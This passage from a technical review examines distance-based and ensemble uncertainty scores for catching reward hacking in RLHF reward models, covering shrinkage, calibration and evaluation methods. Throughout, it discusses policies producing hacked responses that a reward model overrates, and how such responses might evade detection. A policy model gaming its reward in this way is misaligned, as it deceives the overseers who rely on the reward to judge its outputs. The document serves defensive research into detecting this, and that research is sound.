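In the example, the ridge reduces the signal by 91% but the random variation of ordinary responses by only about a third. A tiny ridge only keeps the computation stable. *SABRE* (2026), which tests outlier detectors on image embeddings, applies shrinkage to the covariance and then adds 10⁻⁶ to the diagonal before inverting.

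Shrinkage mixes S with a multiple of the identity matrix. *Covariance Estimation* (2012) explains the trade-off: the sample covariance is right on average but unstable, whereas the identity matrix has little estimation error but may have the wrong structure. In 2004, Ledoit and Wolf derived the mixture that minimises the expected squared error of the covariance, and showed how to estimate its weight from the data:

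α = (estimated sampling error of S) / (squared distance between S and sI)

In the example with d/n = 0.5, the sampling error is about 0.5 per coordinate and the squared distance is 0.98 + 0.5, so α is 0.34. Shrinkage raises the estimated variance of the low-variance directions from 0.01 to 0.34. The formula minimises error in the covariance, and this error is small. But the Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of the covariance, and there the same change reduces the value for these directions from 100 to 3. Even with a hundred times as many responses as coordinates, shrinkage halves their contribution to the distance.

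Shrinkage and a ridge rank responses identically if λ = αs/(1 − α), because the two matrices then differ only by a constant factor. The advantage of Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage is that it chooses α automatically. A developer who cares about low-variance directions could instead choose the ridge that gives the lowest value, on responses left out of the fit, of

log(determinant of Σ) + average squared distance

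This is the likelihood of the held-out responses under a normal distribution, up to sign and constants, and it penalises variances that are too large in any direction.

Ledoit and Wolf state that the simple mixture is enough when d/n is large or the true eigenvalues are close together, and *On the Strong Convergence of the Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator* (2013) draws the same conclusion. But the rogue dimensions of language-model embeddings can spread the eigenvalues far apart. Suppose 4,095 coordinates have variance 1, one has variance 10,000, and there are 8,192 responses. The high-variance coordinate makes S so different from the identity matrix that α falls to about 0.0004. Shrinkage then leaves the smallest estimated variance at about 0.09, almost as far from the true value of 1 as before. Standardising the coordinates first brings α close to 1, which is correct here because all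 the true variances become equal.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) standardises its features before applying Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage. Ledoit and Wolf's more elaborate nonlinear method corrects each eigenvalue separately and can improve considerably on the simple mixture. *Nonparametric Stein-type Shrinkage Covariance Matrix Estimators in High-Dimensional Settings* (2014) reports that one of the quantities in the 2004 formula was biased in simulations with extremely many dimensions, and offers a replacement.

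#### Dropping directions or correlations

Keeping only the leading principal components removes the directions whose variances have the largest relative estimation errors. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) cut 768-dimensional image embeddings to 128 components to speed up one analysis. It then compared the covariances of different image classes with simulated covariances that differed only because of sampling error. The same check would show whether the covariances of topics in a reward model's reference set differ by more than sampling error.

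Truncation is dangerous if hacked responses leave the subspace that ordinary responses occupy. In Yu and colleagues' linear theorem, the reward's error lies entirely outside that subspace, so a truncated distance would detect none of it. One solution is to keep the rest of the embedding as a single term:

D² = t₁²/l₁ + … + tₖ²/lₖ + ‖remainder‖² / (average variance of the remaining directions)

In the example this restores the full 100, because all the remaining directions have the same variance. If their variances differed, it would underweight the directions with the smallest variance.

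A diagonal covariance needs 4,096 variances instead of 8.4 million entries, and each is easy to estimate. But it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values, as the last row of the table shows. It also invalidates the chi-squared test. If 128 standardised coordinates form eight groups of 16, with perfect correlation within each group, the squared distance still averages 128, but its standard deviation is 64 instead of 16, and the test flags about 23% of ordinary responses.

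A smaller latent space reduces d but loses whatever information the encoder discarded. InfoRM's training also pushes the latent vectors towards a standard normal distribution, which makes the identity matrix a sensible target for shrinkage. If the distance uses the randomly drawn latent vector, a coordinate that ignores the response has a variance near 1, and the noise acts like a ridge term added to the covariance. If the distance uses only the vector's mean, such a coordinate has almost no variance, and the covariance could be nearly singular even with few dimensions.

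None of this helps when the signal lies in high-variance directions. As with the longer responses discussed earlier, the random variation of thousands of coordinates hides a shift of a few standard deviations there. *Decodable but Not Detectable* attributes this to whitening itself and finds that shrinkage can only partly fix it. Truncation works better here because it removes much of that variation. The right remedy therefore depends on the directions in which hacked responses differ from normal ones, and a developer needs some known examples of hacking to identify them.

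### Comparisons on language-model embeddings

There seems to be no published comparison of these estimators on a reward model. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) ran the closest test in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768-dimensional embeddings, to sort users' requests by intent, using 5 or 10 examples of each. To detect requests that matched none of the intents, they measured Mahalanobis distance to the nearest intent's mean, with one covariance for all intents. The table gives the probability, as a percentage, that an unfamiliar request scores higher than a familiar one. The fixed shrinkage used α = 0.1.

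| Data | Responses in the covariance | Plain, with pseudoinverse if needed | Diagonal | Fixed shrinkage | Ledoit-Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 15 | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| ROSTD | 120 | 94.4 | 96.8 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| CLINIC150 | 750 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| CLINIC150 | 1,500 | 96.1 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 96.0 |

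With very few examples, any of the three corrections was far better than none, and the three hardly differed. Their differences on ROSTD were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of about 3 points in the 60-response test. With 1,500 examples, the plain covariance was as good as any, and the diagonal one was slightly worse, presumably because there were now enough data to estimate some correlations.

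Talur and colleagues also kept the networks trained on five examples per intent but computed the covariance from about 30,000 requests. On ROSTD the score rose from 85.0 to 98.9. With a threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar requests, the share of familiar requests flagged by mistake fell from 38% to 4%. The extra data therefore recovered nearly all of what the small sample had lost, while shrinkage with 60 requests recovered only part of it, lowering that share to 19%.

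They attribute the poor results partly to the covariance having no inverse. This doesn't fully explain their curve, because most of the improvement came within the first 400 requests, and a 768-coordinate covariance estimated from so few requests still has no inverse. The useful variation probably lay in a few hundred directions. The CLINIC150 result with 750 requests is also hard to reconcile with the equal-variance theory. The theory predicts that the smallest non-zero eigenvalues are most distorted when the number of requests is close to the number of coordinates, but the plain covariance lost only half a point.

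For a reward model with 4,096 coordinates, 2,000 responses would give the same ratio of samples to coordinates as 375 requests did in this test. The test suggests that such a sample might rank responses tolerably well, particularly after shrinkage. But intent classifiers, unlike reward models, are trained to pull their inputs into a few clusters, so a reward model's embeddings may take many more directions to describe.

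### Checking calibration on held-out responses

A developer can set the threshold from responses held out from the fit instead of relying on the chi-squared distribution. The following procedure needs only the SFT model, the reward model and a set of prompts like those planned for reinforcement learning.

1. Divide the prompts, not the responses, into three parts: one for the reference set, one for setting the threshold and one for testing it. Splitting by response would put answers to the same prompt on both sides and make the held-out distances too small.

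2. Fit everything on the reference part: the mean, the covariance, any standardisation, the principal components and the ridge. If the ridge needs tuning, leave out some of the reference prompts for that purpose. If the method filters outliers from the reference set, as InfoRM's does, don't filter the other two parts, because ordinary but unusual answers will also occur in training.

3. Compare the average squared distance on the reference part with the average on the second part. If it is 128 on one and 147 on the other, the difference is the size that Hotelling's distribution predicts for 1,000 responses. A larger difference suggests that the responses depend on one another through their prompts, or that the prompts in the two parts differ. Then refit the covariance on half of the reference prompts. If the held-out average rises substantially, as it would from 147 to 173 in this case, the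 covariance still needs more data.

4. Set the threshold from the second part, using one response per prompt so that the distances are independent. With 2,000 prompts and a target of 1%, take the 1,981st smallest distance. A new response of the same kind then exceeds it with a probability of at most 1%, averaged over possible samples, whatever the shape of the distribution. For any one sample, the actual rate will usually be between about 0.6% and 1.5%.

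5. Measure the flagged share on the third part, first overall and then by topic, language and length. An overall rate of 1% could combine 0.2% on cooking with 9% on law, in which case a separate threshold for each large topic, or a distance from other responses to the same prompt, would work better.

6. Run the test on the policy before its first update. At that point the policy is still the SFT model, so every flag is either a false alarm or a fault that the SFT model already had. If the rate is well above 1%, the training prompts differ from the calibration prompts, and the developer should repeat the fourth step with prompts from the training set that are kept out of training.

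## How the scores should be tested, and how they compare with ensembles

A threshold set on held-out responses controls how often a distance flags ordinary answers, but it doesn't show whether the flagged answers have wrong rewards. To find that out, a developer has to compare the distance with the reward's error for each response, whereas several published tests compare averages.

### Why a rising average is not enough

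Suppose a developer logs four responses at each of three training steps and measures each response's error, meaning how far the reward model overrates it.

| Step | Distances | Errors | Average distance | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 500 | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 5, 5, 7, 7 | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 6 | 3 |

Across steps, average distance and average error have a correlation of exactly 1. Within any one step, the correlation is zero, because the close responses have the same errors as the distant ones. Pooling all twelve responses gives a correlation of 0.54, lower than the 0.63 correlation between step number and error.

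This distance would work as an alarm for the whole run, but it would be useless as a penalty because each policy update compares responses from the same step. Zhang and colleagues' plots of the width against the gap between proxy and gold scores are evidence only that the width could work as an alarm.

Differences between prompts can mislead in the same way, since an unfamiliar topic may raise both the distance and the error for every response. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a similar problem in choosing which cases to send to a more reliable evaluator. Choosing cases by the margin between a judge's scores captured only 5% of the achievable gain, because the margin mixes uncertainty with the difficulty of the prompt. Choosing by the width of the judge's own confidence intervals captured 26%.

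The cleanest test therefore takes two responses to the same prompt, from the same step, and asks which one the reward model overrates more. If r is the reward and g the true reward on the same scale, the difference between their errors is

(r₁ − r₂) − (g₁ − g₂)

The result of the test is the share of pairs in which the more distant response is also the more overrated one, and guessing gives 50%. (A test of Zhang and colleagues' bound would use the size of the error instead, since the bound covers underrated responses too.)

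The reward itself should be a baseline in this test. If the true reward and the error are independent and have equal variance, the model's reward has a correlation of 0.71 with its own error, because high rewards partly reflect positive errors. A distance that merely rises with the reward would therefore seem to predict the error without adding any information to the reward. Comparing responses with similar rewards removes this effect. Length should also be a baseline, since it is easy to compute.

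### What to use as the true reward

A gold reward model can score every response at every step, so it suits a test that needs thousands of comparisons. But the proxy learns from the gold model's labels, so a consistent bias of human labellers, such as a preference for flattery, counts as correct. The test therefore misses the errors that sceptics worry about most, which occur on responses similar to the training data. The gold model may also misjudge the strangest responses, for the same reasons as the proxy.

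Human labels avoid the first problem but are noisy. Suppose the reward model ranks 20% of pairs wrongly, and the distance for a randomly chosen wrongly ranked pair is larger than for a correctly ranked one with probability 0.80. If the labels are also wrong on a random 20% of pairs, half of the reward model's apparent mistakes are label errors, and the measured probability falls to 0.63. Collecting several labels per pair would reverse part of this drop but cost several times as much.

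A language-model judge costs less than human raters and is more consistent, but its mistakes carry over into any test that relies on it. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, the judge DeepSeek-R1 picked the better response in 78.9% of the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, a benchmark of pairs in which style can mislead a reward model. A strong 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 46.6%, below chance. The judge still got about a fifth of these pairs wrong, and they are the ones that most resemble reward hacking. GPT-4's labels of hacked responses in the InfoRM paper may contain similar errors. For questions with checkable answers, as in Yu and colleagues' mathematics tests, correctness is a better measure than human or model judgments, but it doesn't cover open-ended writing.

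### AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) applies when each reward counts as either right or wrong. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains, the curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. Here the true-positive rate is the share of wrong rewards that the threshold flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of right rewards that it flags. The area equals the probability that a random wrong reward has a larger distance than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The image and text results in earlier sections used the same measure, but mostly to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, not wrong rewards from right ones.

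The risk-coverage curve shows what a developer gains by trusting only some of the rewards. Coverage is the share of responses whose reward the developer accepts, and selective risk is the average error on those responses. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) describes the area under this curve, where smaller is better, as a summary of all possible thresholds.

Two scores with the same AUROC can have quite different curves. For example, a reward model might rank two of ten response pairs wrongly. When the pairs are ordered from smallest distance to largest, score A puts the mistakes in 4th and 10th place, and score B puts them in 6th and 8th. Both scores have an AUROC of 11/16, or 0.69.

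| Share of pairs accepted | Mistakes among them, score A | Mistakes among them, score B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% |

Score A suits a developer who wants to discard the most suspicious tenth. Score B suits a developer who trusts the reward model on half the pairs and pays for a judge on the rest. The choice of measure matters in real tests. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared confidence scores for a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions. When the model answered 80% of the questions, its error rate was 36.9% with a likelihood-based score and 27.1% when it was asked to verify its own answers. The share of questions it could answer at a 10% error rate rose from 0.9% to 46.3%.

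Selective risk also depends on the reward model's accuracy. A more accurate reward model has a lower curve even with a random score, so a fair comparison tests every score on the same rewards. Both measures depend only on how a score orders the responses, so squaring every distance changes neither, although it would greatly change a penalty based on distance.

### RewardUQ

The fullest comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models is *RewardUQ*, from a team at ETH Zurich. It covers four estimators.

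| Estimator | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | Spread of the rewards from 20 small networks on the embeddings of one frozen language model |
| Ensemble of low-rank adapters | Spread of the rewards from 8 sets of small trainable additions to the language model's weights, each with its own linear head |
| Bayesian linear head | √(eᵀ H⁻¹ e), for one linear head on frozen embeddings |
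| Dropout | Spread over 20 predictions, each with random parts of the embedding switched off, in a policy trained with DPO |

The dropout method has no reward head, so it infers the reward from how much more likely the response is under the trained policy than under its starting model.

The Bayesian linear head is the embedding-based score in this group. Its matrix H is a ridge term plus the sum of outer products of the differences between chosen and rejected embeddings, so the uncertainty is a confidence width computed with the matrix used in the theory of comparisons. To save computation, the team left out the weights p(1 − p) that appear in the exact Bayesian formula.

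#### How the test works

The team trained on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000). They started from general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from Skywork versions with up to 8 billion that were already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They used adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute these methods need. The final tests were on RewardBench.

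Each estimator gives every response an interval, the reward plus or minus a multiple of the uncertainty. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. Let w be the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, CT the share that it ranks confidently and correctly, and CF the share that it ranks confidently and wrongly. The ranking score is

CT / (w + α(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + αw)

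and the team set α to 0.2. At α = 0 the score depends only on whether confidence goes with being right, and at α = 1 it is simply CT − CF. The team also measured calibration, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and a matching error for the interval bounds.

The ranking score can be higher for a useless uncertainty estimate than for an informative one. Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly and is confident about 40 of the correct rankings and 5 of the wrong ones. Its score is 0.40/0.84 − 0.05/0.36, or 0.34. If the same model had no uncertainty estimate, every prediction would count as confident, and its score would be 0.80/0.84 − 0.20/0.36, or 0.40. The team limited this problem by first requiring good calibration on validation data, but a high score still mixes accuracy, narrow intervals and useful uncertainty. An AUROC for wrongly ranked pairs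 would isolate the usefulness of the uncertainty.

The overlap rule may also be too strict for the Bayesian head. In the earlier example of one-paragraph responses, with a ridge of 1 and a matrix built from differences, each response had a width of about 1, while the gap between the two had a width of 0.10. The team multiplied the Bayesian head's uncertainty by 0.5, so the model would be confident only if the rewards differed by more than 1. If the rule used the width of the gap instead, a difference of more than 0.05 would be enough.

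*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* raises the same objection to ensembles. Three reward models might score a pair of responses (5, 3), (1, −1) and (−2, −4). The standard deviation for each response is 3.5, yet every model scores the first response exactly 2 points higher than the second. The ETH Zurich team added a term to the ensembles' training loss that pulls rewards towards zero, which reduces these shifts between models. Measuring the spread of the gap between the two scores, instead of the spread of each score, would remove the effect of the shifts completely.

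#### What the team found

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on UltraFeedback. With a general-purpose base model, both did worse than the adapters and dropout.

Larger models brought diminishing returns. The share of confident mistakes fell more slowly than the share of confident correct answers rose, which the team attributes to overconfidence. Calibration was mostly good, with an average error below 0.10 for the probabilities and below 0.04 for the bounds. The ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was the worst exception, and its bounds became much less reliable.

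A score computed from embeddings can therefore be competitive with ensembles on ordinary pairs. The team deliberately left out reinforcement learning so they could assess the quality of the estimates without the side effects of policy training. That is a reasonable way to begin, but the scores are meant to flag hacked responses, so they should be tested on those too.

### Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026

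*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* tested a distance-aware uncertainty score on individual pairs of responses. Its 8-billion-parameter reward model takes both responses as input and predicts the difference in reward between them. The uncertainty is computed with a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) and grows as the pair's embedding moves away from those of the training pairs. When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair instead. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly when DeepSeek-R1 judged about a quarter of them.

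| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Judge gets the most uncertain pairs | Judge gets random pairs | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 88.1% |

On RM-Bench, sending uncertain pairs to the judge gained about one and a half times as much as sending random ones. The rank correlation between uncertainty and accuracy was only −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench, so uncertainty does predict errors, but only weakly. The advantage over random pairs was smaller in policy training. With about 18% of comparisons going to the judge, the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 29.8% with uncertain pairs and 28.5% with random ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

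Some of the gain may come from differences in topic that the score picks up. On RM-Bench, sending the judge the uncertain pairs beat sending random ones by 4.5 points in mathematics and 5.1 in code, but by less than 2 in chat and safety. The judge also improves most on the reward model in mathematics and code, so a rule that sent it every mathematics and code question might do as well. RM-Bench has nine comparisons for each of its 1,327 prompts, which would be enough to test the score within prompts. The paper also doesn't compare the score with an ensemble or with the baseline that needs the least compute, which is to send the pairs with the smallest predicted gap.

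Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, kept the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty and measured the squared error of the predicted ratings, which is close to measuring a single point on the risk-coverage curve. On UltraFeedback the error was 1.48 for a random half, 0.95 with dropout, 0.47 with an ensemble and 0.38 with their distributional reward model, which predicts a range of rewards instead of one. On a safety dataset, however, the ensemble's error was 0.110 and dropout's was 0.073.

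Each method also made its own predictions, so a low error could reflect better predictions instead of a better choice of which predictions to trust. Pan and colleagues list a Bayesian last-layer method among their baselines, which would have been the closest thing to a confidence width, but their results table doesn't include it.

Outside reward modelling, *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compares plain and relative Mahalanobis distance for models that operate a computer through its screen. Relative Mahalanobis distance did better in every setting. In one setting its AUROC was 0.859, while plain distance had 0.386, which is worse than guessing. A poor result for one distance is therefore weak evidence against the others.

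### What would show that a distance can replace an ensemble

None of the studies of distances or related scores on reward models passes every part of the test. The table shows which parts each one passes.

| Study | Score | Unit of comparison | Compares responses to the same prompt | Responses from a policy trained against the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Confidence width | Batch averages | No | Yes |
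| *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* | Mahalanobis distance in a bottleneck | Single responses | No | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | Prediction error | Single responses | Yes | No |
| *RewardUQ* | Width from a Bayesian linear head | Pairs | No, ranks pairs across prompts | No |
| *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* | SNGP uncertainty | Pairs | No, ranks pairs across prompts | No, in the benchmark tests |

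Whether a distance score is worth using also depends on the kind of ensemble it is compared with. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten complete reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter language model take up roughly 90 gigabytes, while ten heads on one frozen copy take up 9.34, as much as a single model. A distance score needs far less memory than ten complete models, so it could be worth using if it were nearly as accurate, but it saves no memory over a set of heads and would have to be more accurate than they are.

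Small ensembles give noisy estimates of variance. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, the variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%. Suppose one response's true variance is twice another's, and the members' scores are independent and normally distributed. Five members then rank the two responses' variances in the wrong order 26% of the time, and three members do so a third of the time. A distance has no such randomness once the reference set is fixed, though it may be consistently wrong.

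A decisive experiment would train one main reward model on gold-labelled pairs, then train a set of extra heads and several complete copies to serve as ensembles. The main model would supply the rewards throughout, so that only the uncertainty scores differed. A policy would train against it, and each score would be tested on how well it ranks responses to the same prompt, from the same training step, by the size of their reward errors. If a distance score and an ensemble disagree on 30% of response pairs, detecting a 2-point difference in their success rates requires about 3,000 prompts with one pair each. The experiment would also test the two scores combined. If the combination clearly beats each score alone, they detect different errors, and the distance score is useful alongside the ensemble but doesn't replace it.

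The researchers should then repeat the measurement on policies trained with each score as a penalty, because a score that ranked errors well at first may stop doing so once a policy has trained against it. They should tune the strength of each penalty separately, on prompts outside the test set, and compare the best gold score each policy reaches. Finally, they should have people label a few hundred of the highest-scoring responses to check whether both methods miss errors that the gold model also makes.
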